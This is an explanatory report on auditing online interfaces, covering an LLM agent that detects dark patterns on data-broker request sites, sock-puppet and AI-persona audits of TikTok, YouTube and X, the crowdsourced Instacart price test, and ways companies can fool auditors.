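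*DeceptiLens* (Kocyigit, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) focuses on explanations. The tool gives OpenAI's GPT-4o model a screenshot and reference documents about a dark pattern. The model reasons step by step, decides whether the pattern is present, and cites the documents it used. Experts then judged the same screens and rated the model's explanations. The researchers report high accuracy and explanations that experts could verify, which would help an official who has to justify a decision. But the tool cannot determine from one screenshot what happens after a click.

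*Building UI/UX Dataset for Dark Pattern Detection* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 92.8% for a fast detection program, but the score is for locating buttons, checkboxes, input fields, pop-ups and QR codes. Locating these elements is easier than deciding whether they are misleading, which someone still has to do.

The automated tools for phone apps also needed a person to explore each app and find its screens, as *From Exploration to Revelation* (2024) pointed out. An agent can do both the exploring and the labelling.

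### What two people saw on 100 sites

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people the right to see the personal information a company holds about them. Each company designs its own way of handling requests, which leaves plenty of room for obstruction. Sun and colleagues took 475 website addresses from California's public register of data brokers and dropped 19 that did not work.

The team needed correct answers to compare the agent's results with, so they began with 100 of the sites, picked at random. An annotator in California started from each broker's home page, looked for the instructions, opened the request form and found out what it required. The annotator used real personal details but stopped before sending anything. The team kept screenshots of every page and a video of each session with spoken comments.

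Two annotators then looked for dark patterns in these records, using the scheme by Gray, Santos and colleagues. For each suspicious feature, they asked whether it fell short of what a reasonable customer would expect and, if so, how it hindered the customer. One feature could count under several headings. For example, if a privacy policy says that people can apply by email or web form, but gives no email address and offers only a link marked "Do Not Sell My Personal Information", the missing address and the misleading link are separate faults.

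The annotators disagreed a good deal at first. Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0% when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 100% when they always agree. Kappa was 51.9% on the first 20 sites. The annotators then discussed their differences, labelled another 20 sites separately, and reached 73.7%.

For example, suppose that each annotator reports a given pattern on 40% of sites. They would agree on 52% of sites by chance alone. A kappa of 51.9% would then mean that they agreed on about 77% of sites, and a kappa of 73.7% that they agreed on about 87%. Even after practice, two people who had studied the same definitions would disagree on about one site in eight.

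Agreement was not much higher for online shops. In the 2019 crawl, two researchers judged a sample of 200 text clusters and reached a kappa of 0.74, or 74% on the same scale.

After the joint practice, one annotator labelled the remaining 60 broker sites alone, so the labels for most of the sites depend on one person's judgement. The annotators found 14 types of dark pattern. Sun and colleagues excluded six that appeared fewer than 20 times, because scores based on so few cases would be unreliable. The study therefore does not show how well the agent detects rare patterns.

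### Four sets of instructions

The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5 to plan its actions and interpret the code and screenshots. For every site, it answered yes or no for each of the eight patterns. When it answered yes, it also had to give the route it had taken, the part of the page at fault, an explanation and a confidence score. The system saved the pages and a video of the session.

The researchers tried four prompts. The simplest contained the task and the definitions of the patterns. They then told the model to act as an auditor, added worked examples, and finally asked it to reason in the same explicit steps as the examples.

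| Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and definitions | 70.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| With the role of auditor | 63.6% | 49.9% | 73.3% |
| With the role and examples | 83.5% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| With the role, examples and explicit reasoning | 86.7% | 88.0% | 74.4% |

Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no answers that matched the human labels. It can be misleading because most of those labels were no. In the final test, a program that always answered no would have been right about 63% of the time.

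The auditor role made the agent report more real patterns, but half of its reports were then wrong. The examples helped most, raising precision by 30 percentage points and leaving recall almost unchanged, so they mainly stopped the agent from objecting to acceptable designs. The further gain from explicit reasoning was too small to rule out chance.

However, Sun and colleagues based many of the examples on the 100 test sites. They removed the companies' details, but the examples still described the kinds of obstruction the agent would meet in the test. They also used those sites to choose the best prompt. The agent's scores could well be lower on unfamiliar sites, but the researchers did not check this by labeling the other 356 sites by hand.

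With the best prompt, 98.5% of the explanations for correctly identified patterns cited real evidence and the right kind of harm. This figure excludes false alarms. An official would receive explanations for those too, and the study does not show how persuasive those explanations were.

Overall, the agent performed close to the level of a trained person. Its kappa against the final human labels, calculated from the published scores, is about 71%, compared with 73.7% between the two annotators. Much higher scores would be hard to interpret because the labels are partly a matter of opinion.

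### Why the agent missed hidden information

Performance varied widely between the eight patterns.

| Pattern | Example | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual prominence | Something irrelevant draws attention away from the privacy controls | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Adding steps | The form takes one identifier at a time, so people with two email addresses must repeat it | 95.2% | 90.9% |
| Creating barriers | The form demands a government ID or a biometric check | 91.3% | 85.7% |
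| Feedforward ambiguity | A link for data requests leads to a page for creating an account | 94.1% | 76.2% |
| Information without context | The instructions appear only under "Contact Us" | 93.3% | 75.7% |
| Privacy mazes | Several pages each give part of the instructions | 61.5% | 72.7% |
| Conflicting information | One page allows requests by email and another insists on the form | 95.7% | 71.0% |
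| Hidden information | A section on Californian rights omits a way to apply that another page mentions | 85.0% | 40.5% |

The agent missed 68 patterns, 25 of which were hidden information, and raised 27 false alarms, ten of them for privacy mazes. These counts are calculated from the percentages.

The agent did best when all the evidence was on one page. A demand for a passport, for example, appears in the text of the form. To recognise conflicting information, the agent has to find two pages, remember what was on the first and notice that the second contradicts it. If an agent managed each of these three steps 90% of the time, it would complete all three only 73% of the time.

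Hidden information is harder still to detect, because the agent has to notice that something is missing. The section on Californian rights may look complete to anyone who has not found the other page. Companies can also put details in a collapsed section or behind a link that looks like ordinary text. The agent received screenshots, but these did not help if it had not opened the section.

Sun and colleagues suspect that memory was part of the problem. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long visit the system may shorten or summarise its earlier observations. A detail that seemed unimportant on the first page could disappear before the agent reached the page that contradicted it. They did not test this explanation by giving the agent a better memory. They suggest that future agents should open every collapsed section and keep a separate list of important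 facts, such as each application method and required document.

Other mistakes involved judgement. A broker has good reason to check people's identity, so that it doesn't send someone's file to a stranger, but demanding a biometric scan may be excessive. The researchers propose that an agent should first record what the site requires and only then judge whether it is excessive, and that it should be able to answer that it is unsure.

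A generated interface would make the memory problem worse. An agent that has forgotten the first page cannot go back and reread it, so it has to save every screen as it goes.

### The runs that failed

All these scores come from visits that the agent completed. The browser software reported success on 95% of the 100 labelled sites and 89% of the other 356, but it sometimes counted a visit as successful when the agent had given up halfway through a form. A stricter check lowered the figures to 87% and 79%, or 81% overall.

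Sun and colleagues sorted the failures into six kinds:

- **Automation instability (26.7% of failures):** the browser crashed, the network failed or the visit ran out of time.
- **Security barriers (25.8%):** the site blocked the agent, for example with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out programs.
- **Interaction failure (24.4%):** the agent found the form but did not uncover all its fields.
- **Navigation failure (10.1%):** the agent could not find a way to make a request.
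- **Content format limitations (7.8%):** the instructions were in a format that the agent could not use, such as some PDF files.
- **Agent instability (5.1%):** the agent's own plans or records became incomplete or inconsistent.

Leaving out these visits makes sense for measuring how well the agent judges what it has seen, but it overstates how much an authority would find. If dark patterns were as common on the sites where the visit failed as on those where it succeeded, the agent would have detected about 65% of the patterns on the 100 labelled sites, not 74%. At the lower completion rate on the unlabelled sites, the figure would be about 59%.

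The real loss could be greater, because some obstructive designs may themselves cause failures. If the agent cannot find a request form, the company may have hidden it. Sun and colleagues recognised this but counted such cases as failed visits, since they could not tell a hidden form from a fault in the agent's search. They also chose not to disguise the agent or bypass security checks, so a company could avoid inspection by putting a CAPTCHA in front of its worst pages.

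### How common the patterns seemed

With the best prompt, the agent reported barriers on 48.6% of the completed visits to the other 356 sites. Some brokers demanded government identification, and some required people to download a phone app. The agent also reported information without context on 34.5% of visits and hidden information on 21.1%.

These percentages are the shares of sites that the agent flagged, and it missed more than half of the hidden information on the labelled sites. If it made errors at the same rate on the other sites, hidden information was present on about 44% of the sites. The paper's figures for the 100 labelled sites seem to have the same problem. The paper also reports a prevalence of 21.1% for hidden information on those sites, but the test scores imply that the annotators found it on about 45% of the sites scored.

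Sun and colleagues describe the sites' design and do not claim that the brokers broke the law. Officials would still have to link each design to a legal requirement, a step that the practitioners interviewed by Rossi and Parkin insisted on.

### When only one alarm in nine is right

The agent's 88% precision depends on how often the patterns occurred. The test covered 713 combinations of a site and a pattern. The annotators had marked the pattern as present in 266 of them (37%), and the agent found 198 of these. It raised 27 false alarms in the other 447, a false-alarm rate of 6%.

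Suppose that an authority collects a million generated subscription screens and checks them for one dark pattern, which appears on 1% of them. The 1% is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real figure. Suppose also that the agent's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

Of the million screens, 10,000 contain the dark pattern. The agent finds 7,440 of them and misses 2,560. The other 990,000 screens are fair, but 6% of them (59,400) set off false alarms. The authority therefore receives 66,840 alarms, of which 7,440, or about 11%, are correct.

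As a formula:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

| Prevalence of the dark pattern | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 37%, as on the labelled broker sites | 88% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only 27 cases. A standard calculation gives a plausible range of roughly 4% to 9%. At a prevalence of 1%, between one alarm in seven and one in twelve would be correct. Generated screens may also differ so much from brokers' request forms that neither figure applies to them.

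Checking for more patterns produces more false alarms. If the agent checked completely fair screens for eight patterns, with a 6% chance of error on each pattern, it would raise at least one false alarm on about 39% of the screens, assuming the errors were independent.

The authority could not even reliably estimate the dark pattern's prevalence from the number of alarms. The agent would raise an alarm on 6.0% of the million screens if none contained the pattern, and on 6.7% if 1% did. This difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about the false-alarm rate.

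An auditor would learn more by running the same agent on pages generated before and after a change in the generator's instructions and comparing the results. If alarms rose from 7% to 20%, the auditor would have reason to examine the new instructions, but would also need to check that a harmless change of style had not caused the increase.

### Adding a second check

A second program could check every alarm. If it had the same recall and false-alarm rate as the first, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would confirm 5,535 of the 7,440 correct alarms and only 3,564 of the 59,400 false ones. About 61% of the remaining alarms would be correct, and staff would review about 9,100 screens instead of 66,840. But this process would find only 55% of the dark patterns.

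Two programs based on the same language model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so a second check would be more useful if it relied on different evidence. An ordinary program could search the page's code for checkboxes that start out ticked, or add up the charges and compare them with the total on the screen. Such programs are narrow, but their results don't depend on whether a language model classifies a design as unfair.

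People could review all 66,840 alarms instead, but at five minutes each, this would take one person about three years of full-time work. The agent cost about $0.52 per broker, so the reviewers could easily cost more than the inspection. Sun and colleagues still recommend having the agent sort cases and people decide the doubtful ones. Their own annotators disagreed, which suggests that a serious case should have more than one reviewer.

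Reviewing alarms does not find the 2,560 screens that the agent missed. They are among more than 930,000 that it cleared, so a reviewer would have to check about 365 cleared screens, on average, to find one. An authority that only wants to know how common the pattern is could review random samples of the flagged and cleared screens, which would take far less time than checking every alarm.

### Whether newer models would help

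Models have improved since GPT-5, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the broker study with a newer one. Related work suggests that larger models are not necessarily better at detecting dark patterns. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested language models as guards that look for dark patterns while an agent carries out tasks on the web. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised the presence and type of the pattern in 61% of individual steps, compared with 39% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. When one correct detection per task was enough, their scores rose to 66% and 63%.

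In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to protect such agents, penalizing some mistakes more heavily than others. The detector also derives general advice from past failures. In 1,407 test scenarios, it made agents 53.8% less susceptible to deceptive designs. This is a good result for protection, but it does not provide a false-alarm rate for an audit of live websites.

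For large-scale screening, fewer false alarms would matter more than better recall. To reach 88% precision at a prevalence of 1%, the agent would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 6% to about 0.1% without missing more patterns. If it instead caught every pattern but kept its present false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in seven would be correct.

An authority can also raise the share of correct alarms by choosing which screens to check. If it started with screens that users had complained about, and 30% of those contained the dark pattern, the same agent's alarms would be right about 84% of the time. This would work for generated screens if the users had kept copies. For patterns that spread over several pages, they would need to have saved every page, and few people do that before they suspect something is wrong.

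## Simulated users on TikTok and the same audit repeated three years later

Researchers can simulate users instead of depending on what real users happened to save. A sock puppet is an account or browser that a researcher or program runs while posing as a user, to record what a service shows it. The researcher can save every screen from the first visit and knows everything the simulated user did beforehand.

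The audits in this section mostly studied social media feeds. Like a generated interface, a TikTok feed is different for each person, and nobody can get the same sequence of videos again. In early 2025, a Slovak team repeated an audit of TikTok's feed more than three years after the original. The team reached different conclusions about what influences the feed, and found that part of its own experiment might not have worked.

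### Training an account and checking the result

In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) tested whether reading news on other websites changes what YouTube recommends. Each puppet started with a fresh browser and watched one sports video, because YouTube recommends nothing to a new visitor. The researchers saved the resulting recommendations as a baseline. Once a day for the next five days, the puppet opened 20 news articles and then went back to YouTube's home page. Different groups of puppets read different kinds of news, and a control group read none.

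In early results from 100 puppets, YouTube's recommendations became more similar to known false claims in an ordinary browser, but not in one that blocks tracking. The increase was only 0.0134 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. If later results confirm it, a puppet that never visits other websites may get different recommendations than a real person would.

Training can also fail. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) wanted accounts that TikTok would treat as politically left-leaning or right-leaning. In a pilot, watching partisan videos alone did not change the feed enough. The accounts therefore searched for well-known channels such as Fox News or MSNBC and watched 50 of their videos a day for three days. The researchers then checked each account's recommended videos. An account passed if more than 35% of them were political and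 videos from its assigned side outnumbered those from the other. Seventeen of the 20 accounts passed, four of them after extra training. Without this check, the researchers could have mistaken failed training for a lack of personalisation.

Finally, auditors need to measure how much results differ by chance. They run twins, which are accounts with the same profile and behaviour, and compare their results. A difference between two kinds of account is evidence of personalisation only if it is larger than the difference between twins. Yan and Wu compared the comments that 22 accounts saw under 65 videos, both within each political group and between groups. To test whether a gap could be due to chance, they shuffled the data at random 1,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. All the accounts saw nearly the same comments, but on some videos the order differed more between political groups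 than within them.

### Nine person-months to repeat an audit

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues set out to repeat two earlier studies of which user actions do most to personalise TikTok's main feed. They focused mainly on the one Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman published in 2022.

The new audit ran accounts in pairs. Each account watched 250 videos per session, in four sessions about a day apart. In all but one pair, one account was the control and the other differed from it in a single way, such as appearing to be in another country, watching some videos for longer, liking videos or following their creators. The two accounts in the remaining pair did not differ.

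The work took five months and about nine person-months. The code from the 2022 study lacked essential parts, and the link to the other study's code did not work. The published descriptions left out details such as how long a puppet should watch certain videos. In some of the original tests, puppets spent less time on the videos they were supposed to like than on the rest, and the new team corrected this. One of the original interests was a sports event that had long since ended.

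TikTok had changed too. About one video in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 was a livestream, so the program had to recognise and handle both. The code of TikTok's pages changed several times during the audit and differed between countries. TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts too quickly for the team to run the audit there. Mosnar and colleagues suspected that their proxy servers had led to the bans, because some were not in the country they were supposed to be in. These servers relay an account's traffic to make it appear to come from another country.

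Chance variation had also increased. The team measured how many hashtags the videos in two feeds had in common, and twin accounts averaged 10% similarity, compared with 35% in the 2022 study. An auditor who relied on the old figure would mistake ordinary differences between identical accounts for personalisation.

### Which actions shaped the feed

Boeker and Urman had found that following a creator personalised the feed most. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos had the largest effect, especially when a simulated user played a video four times, and that following came second. Liking videos at random seemed to make TikTok try out a wider range of subjects, while liking videos on chosen subjects eventually brought more videos on those subjects.

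The evidence for this ranking is weak. When puppets watched some videos for longer, the similarity between their feeds and the control feeds fell by only 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points between the first and last 125 videos. A different measure, the popularity of the recommended videos, gave no consistent ranking.

The choice of measure also affected the results for location. When the team measured the share of hashtags in common, most foreign feeds were about a tenth as similar to American feeds as American feeds were to one another. When it counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag, or even part of one, the figures were about 65% and 80% to 90%. Both measures indicate that location matters, but they give very different estimates of how much.

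### What TikTok's records revealed about the audit

After the audit, the team requested the puppets' data from TikTok under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that lets people obtain the personal data a company holds about them. The viewing histories matched the team's own records almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, whereas likes and follows made in the phone app did appear in the data.

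TikTok's recommendation system may therefore have ignored these actions. If so, the audit compared watching with two actions that had no effect, so watching was bound to rank first. This is not certain, since a company could use an action that it omits from the file it sends. But without the request, the team would have had much less reason to doubt its result.

An auditor of generated interfaces could use the same check. If a company's data on a puppet lack the age or purchases the auditor gave it, the generator may never have received them, and finding no difference between puppets' interfaces would be weak evidence that it treats everyone alike.

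### How long a finding stays valid

The replication does not show when the earlier findings stopped being true or whether they were ever right. The recommendation system, the videos and the audit method had all changed, and Mosnar and colleagues could not separate the effects of these changes. When they repeated some tests over a short period with new pairs of accounts, the results did not differ significantly.

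In a later audit from the same institute, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026 and recorded more than 80,000 videos. Four accounts showed equal interest in both sides of American politics, and TikTok gave them more left-leaning than right-leaning videos. Earlier studies, from around the 2024 election, had found that TikTok favoured the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that political events at the time may have affected their result.

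A sock-puppet finding is therefore best treated as a measurement of the service at one point in time. An authority that orders a company to change its service should run the same program shortly before and shortly after the change, because a result from three years earlier would be a poor baseline. It should also keep everything the service showed the puppets.

Findings about generated interfaces could become outdated even faster, because a company could rewrite its generator's instructions in an afternoon. After five months of preparation, an auditor might be testing a different generator from the one that prompted the audit.

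### Accounts run by AI agents

Older puppets followed fixed scripts, such as liking every video with a certain hashtag, but language models can now make these choices. In the audit by Pecher and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read each video's description and a transcript of its sound, then decided whether the account should watch, like and save the video or skip it. The model identified the subject correctly 95% to 98% of the time on a set of hand-labelled videos.

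In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) gave their program a goal instead of a personality. The program learns by trial and error which actions make TikTok's phone app show more of a chosen subject. In one experiment, it got TikTok to show twice as much negative content about mental health as in a control run. An auditor could use a similar program to search for requests that lead a generator to produce a false countdown clock. This would show that the generator can produce one, but not how often ordinary customers see it.

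In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) designed a system that separates who a user appears to be from how the user behaves. The two normally go together, so if older customers see more offers for annual plans, the service may be responding to their age or to what they click on.

The researchers wrote 14 personas based on American census and survey data, each with an age, gender, location, race, education level and political outlook. They tested the system on the social network X in November 2024. For every post, OpenAI's GPT-4o received the persona's description and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

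The plan was to create 80 accounts for each persona, in four groups of 20. In the baseline group, the profile matched the persona. Each of the other groups gave X one different signal, which was a new birth date, a name that suggested another gender, or an internet address in a different place. The description that guided the model's choices stayed the same, so an account registered to a 70-year-old could behave exactly like one registered to a 35-year-old. For age, the researchers could then calculate:

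effect of age = average result with the new age − average result with the original age, for the same behaviour

This tests what X would have shown the same user if the user had given a different age. It does not predict what a real 70-year-old would see, because that person would probably behave differently too. The system can also compare one persona with another, or X's recommended feed with its chronological feed for the same account.

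### What the personas saw on X

Toxic posts were 39% more common in the recommended feed than in the chronological one. The increase was 80% for left-leaning personas, with no clear change for right-leaning ones. Right-leaning posts were more common in the recommended feed for both groups.

Changing the age, gender or location had little consistent effect across all the personas. Of 18 average effects, two were statistically significant, and neither remained so after a correction for the number of tests. Of 252 effects on individual personas, 26 were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. The same change could increase a type of content for one persona and reduce it for another, so the effects cancelled out in the average. Morosini and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory because each group was small.

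The same could happen with generated interfaces. If a generator gave the annual plan more prominence for older people with one purchase history and for younger people with another, an auditor who compared only the averages for old and young might find no difference.

The study still faced practical difficulties despite using AI agents. The researchers planned 1,120 accounts, but 294 failed X's verification during creation, leaving 826. Half of these were active for 12 days or fewer of the 24-day experiment. Every account needed its own email inbox and a suitable internet address, and the team built software to recover accounts that X had locked. The paper appeared in July 2026, about 19 months after the last session.

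### Counting sessions instead of comparing pages

Even simulated users with identical profiles would nearly always get different generated pages, so comparing two pages reveals little. The auditor has to choose a feature in advance, such as a pre-ticked box for a paid extra, and measure the share of sessions in which it appears. That share applies to one kind of user and request over one period.

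If the pattern appears in a share *q* of sessions and the sessions are independent, the chance of missing it in *n* sessions is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is small, an auditor needs about 3/*q* sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

| How often the pattern appears | Sessions needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 session in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
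| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |

Generating 3,000 pages at one or two minutes each would take one account 50 to 100 hours. Twenty accounts running at the same time could finish in a day.

By the same calculation, an auditor who finds no cases in 3,000 sessions can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. On a service with 10 million such sessions a month, up to about 10,000 could still contain the pattern.

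### Comparing two personas

Suppose that an auditor runs 1,000 sessions with a 30-year-old persona and 1,000 with a 70-year-old persona that behaves in the same way. The pre-ticked box appears in 20 sessions for the younger persona and 40 for the older one. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by the amount of variation to expect from chance:

z = (0.04 − 0.02) ÷ √(0.03 × 0.97 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 2.6

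The 0.03 is the rate for both groups combined. If the generator treated the two personas alike, a gap this large in either direction would occur slightly less than 1% of the time.

This is fairly strong evidence if the auditor planned only one comparison. If the auditor had checked eight patterns, a common correction would require a probability below about 0.6% for each, and this result would fail. If the screens were labelled with the same error rates as the agent that inspected the data brokers, the expected z would drop to about 1.1.

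Sessions from the same account also tend to resemble one another, so Morosini and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics. Suppose that each persona had 20 accounts with 50 sessions each, and that results within an account had a correlation of only 0.05. The 1,000 sessions would then provide as much information as about 290 independent ones, and z would fall to 1.4, which could easily be chance. Using more accounts with fewer sessions each would help, but platforms make accounts hard to create.

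An audit with a small sample can also miss real differences. If the true rates were 2% and 4%, an audit with 1,000 independent sessions per persona would miss the difference about one time in four. If the rates were 0.2% and 0.4%, the auditor would need about 11,700 sessions per persona for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### A trait that no puppet has

Larger samples do not help when a generator aims a pattern at a trait that none of the puppets has. Suppose a shopping assistant can read its users' email and shows a false countdown clock only to people who have received a notice about a missed payment. If 5% of customers have such a notice and see the clock in half of their sessions, it appears in 2.5% of all sessions. For puppets with empty inboxes, *q* is zero, so the chance of missing the clock in *n* sessions is (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1, however large *n* is. After three million sessions,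 the auditor would conclude that fewer than one session in a million had the clock.

The company need not have planned this. A generator that optimises pages for sales could discover that people with money worries respond to deadlines.

The auditor can add traits to the puppets, but ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 kinds of user, and running 3,000 sessions with each would take about three million sessions. Testing one trait at a time requires fewer sessions, but the results from X suggest that a trait's effect can depend on the others.

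Some traits are also hard to fake, such as ten years of purchases. Pecher and colleagues used new accounts, as did Morosini and colleagues, and both teams warn that platforms may treat new accounts differently. Volunteers who record their own screens have real histories, but the auditor has less control over what they do.

### Services that behave better for an auditor

A service can also treat auditors differently because it recognises them. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, to check for scams. Meta's staff identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted advertisements that looked fraudulent, according to internal documents in a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025). The documents indicate that Meta wanted to keep officials and reporters from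 finding problematic advertisements. A few months later, its staff reported finding none for four days in a row.

Meta replied that this was not misleading, because it had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. That would have protected some users, but the searches no longer gave regulators a fair sample of the advertisements that remained.

A generator could likewise show harmless pages to suspected inspectors. It could also do so by accident if it writes plainer pages for new accounts, which it knows little about.

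In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculated how little a company may need to cheat to pass an audit. They considered a regulator that tests whether a model gives favourable decisions to two groups at similar rates. If the audit covers 200 people from each group, changing one answer moves a group's rate by half a percentage point. A company whose model exceeds the permitted gap by one percentage point can therefore pass by changing two of the 400 answers.

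The auditor can include control cases for which it already knows the model's true answer from ordinary use of the service. If the company changes one of these answers, the auditor will notice. But if there are five control cases and each has an 80% chance of escaping the company's notice, the chance of catching the two changed answers is only about 2%.

Godinot and colleagues propose to hide the sample from the company. The company first answers a much longer list of cases and commits to those answers so that it can't alter them later. The auditor then reads a random selection, using a cryptographic method that hides from the company which answers were read. To be reasonably sure of passing, the company has to change answers throughout the list, which makes it more likely to change a control case.

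In calculations based on three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The chance remained very small when one group made up only 8% of the list, even with 50 control cases. The proof also gives a number of changes that would let the company pass, though a clever company might need fewer.

An authority could have a company generate pages for a long list of simulated users and then read a hidden sample. Control cases would be less useful than they are for a model that makes yes-or-no decisions. Such a model should normally give the same answer twice, so a different answer is suspicious, whereas a page generator's output varies anyway.

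The authority could instead compare rates between an open audit and a secret one. If a pre-ticked box appeared in none of the open audit's 1,000 sessions but in 20 of 1,000 sessions run by undisclosed puppets with the same persona, z would be about 4.5. Chance would be very unlikely to explain that difference, but the authority would still have to rule out other differences between the two sets of accounts.

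*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) develops ways to detect manipulated answers using what the auditor already knows, but describes protection against advanced manipulation as an unsolved problem. The approach works only if the company does not know exactly what the auditor expects. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses the possibility that an auditor secretly helps the company by reporting false results. Its system compares each auditor's new reports with that auditor's earlier ones.

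### Fake accounts and the law

Platforms' terms of service commonly forbid fake or automated accounts. Mosnar and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act allows researchers to break these terms when they study systemic risks, such as the spread of harmful content. The article requires very large platforms and search engines to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data on their services. It does not mention fake accounts, so a court might read it more narrowly. A page that a model generates for one logged-in customer may not count as publicly accessible, and most online shops are too small for the article to apply.

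Morosini and colleagues rely on the US case *Sandvig v. Barr*, brought by researchers who wanted to use fake accounts to test websites for discrimination. That case concerned criminal liability under a federal computer misuse law. A company can still close a researcher's accounts or sue for breach of contract.

Puppets can also affect real users. Yan and Wu avoided likes and follows partly because these would have inflated public counts. On a shopping site, puppets that put a product in their baskets could distort messages about how many people want it.

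Public authorities may have more freedom than researchers, because EU law lets national consumer authorities make test purchases under a cover identity. They may need this power to inspect the pages that customers see after paying, such as the cancellation process in the Amazon case. Each puppet would need its own subscription to reach those pages.

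## The Instacart price test and other audits run by volunteers

Auditors can also recruit real users for a crowdsourced audit, in which volunteers contribute records of what a service showed them. On 9 December 2025, three American organisations published a crowdsourced audit of Instacart, a grocery delivery service. They found that Instacart showed people different prices for the same item in the same store at the same time. Instacart ended its price tests 13 days after publication.

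The three organisations were the product-testing group Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, and the news organisation More Perfect Union.

### Identical baskets on a video call

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests in September 2025, at three Safeway and two Target stores in four cities. In four of the tests, volunteers joined an hour-long video call, opened Instacart, selected the same store and added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets. They took screenshots of the prices, answered questions about themselves and stopped before paying. They chose pickup or entered the store's address, so delivery could not affect the prices.

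For the fifth test, everyone was in the same conference room in Washington, D.C., about a mile from the store. The results looked the same as in the online tests.

The researchers received data from 437 people and could use 193 of the submissions. About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gaps were 23%. The cost of a whole basket varied by about 7%.

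| Item or basket | Store | Prices shown during the same test |
|---|---|---|
| A dozen Lucerne eggs | Safeway, Washington, D.C. | $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69, $4.79 |
| Wheat Thins crackers | Safeway, Seattle | $3.99, $4.31, $4.69, $4.89 |
| Whole basket | Safeway, Seattle | $114.34, $119.85, $123.93 |
| Whole basket | Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43, $84.81, $84.92, $87.91, $90.47 |

The shoppers also fell into distinct groups. At the Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly everyone belonged to one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same set of prices. Mistakes by volunteers or changes during the hour would not produce such a regular pattern.

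Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the 7% variation could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. This is close to a worst case. In the published totals, the most expensive basket at each store cost between 4.5% and 8.4% more than the cheapest, so the 7% seems to measure the gap between those two baskets. A household would pay $1,200 more only if it were always in the most expensive group and were compared with a household always in the cheapest.

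Some of the differences did not affect what people paid. At one Safeway, everyone saw ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some shoppers and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others, so some seemed to be getting a bigger discount. Each screen looked plausible by itself, and shoppers could notice the difference only by comparing screens.

### Random tests or personal prices

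Instacart said that ten retailers were running short price tests through its service, and that most customers saw the standard price. It said it assigned customers to test groups at random, by product category and location, without using personal or demographic data. The tests used technology from Eversight, a company Instacart bought in 2022. Instacart had told retailers on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment".

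Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a markup to cover its own costs. It had been testing how much to add.

The researchers found no meaningful differences in price by age, race, gender, income or earlier use of Instacart. This fits Instacart's account, but 193 people are too few to rule out small effects, and the researchers did not collect shopping histories in the Safeway tests. James (2026) points out in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that a difference in price does not establish that a company used someone's personal data.

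The study could not identify the normal price either. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for the crackers. The screenshots would look the same whether Instacart was overcharging most people or giving a minority a discount.

### What the company and regulators did next

On 22 December, Instacart announced that retailers could no longer use Eversight to test item prices on its service. It promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same store and time would see the same prices. But it told Consumer Reports that retailers and food brands could still test promotions and discounts (*Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*). Instacart had also told the researchers that brands that advertise with it may use data on customers' behaviour to decide on discounts. Two families could therefore see the same price but get different offers.

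By then, Reuters had reported that the FTC was investigating Instacart's pricing technology. The agency would not confirm this but said it was "disturbed" by what it had read. A $60 million settlement between the FTC and Instacart, announced on 18 December, concerned other practices, including claims of free delivery and enrolment in a paid membership without proper consent.

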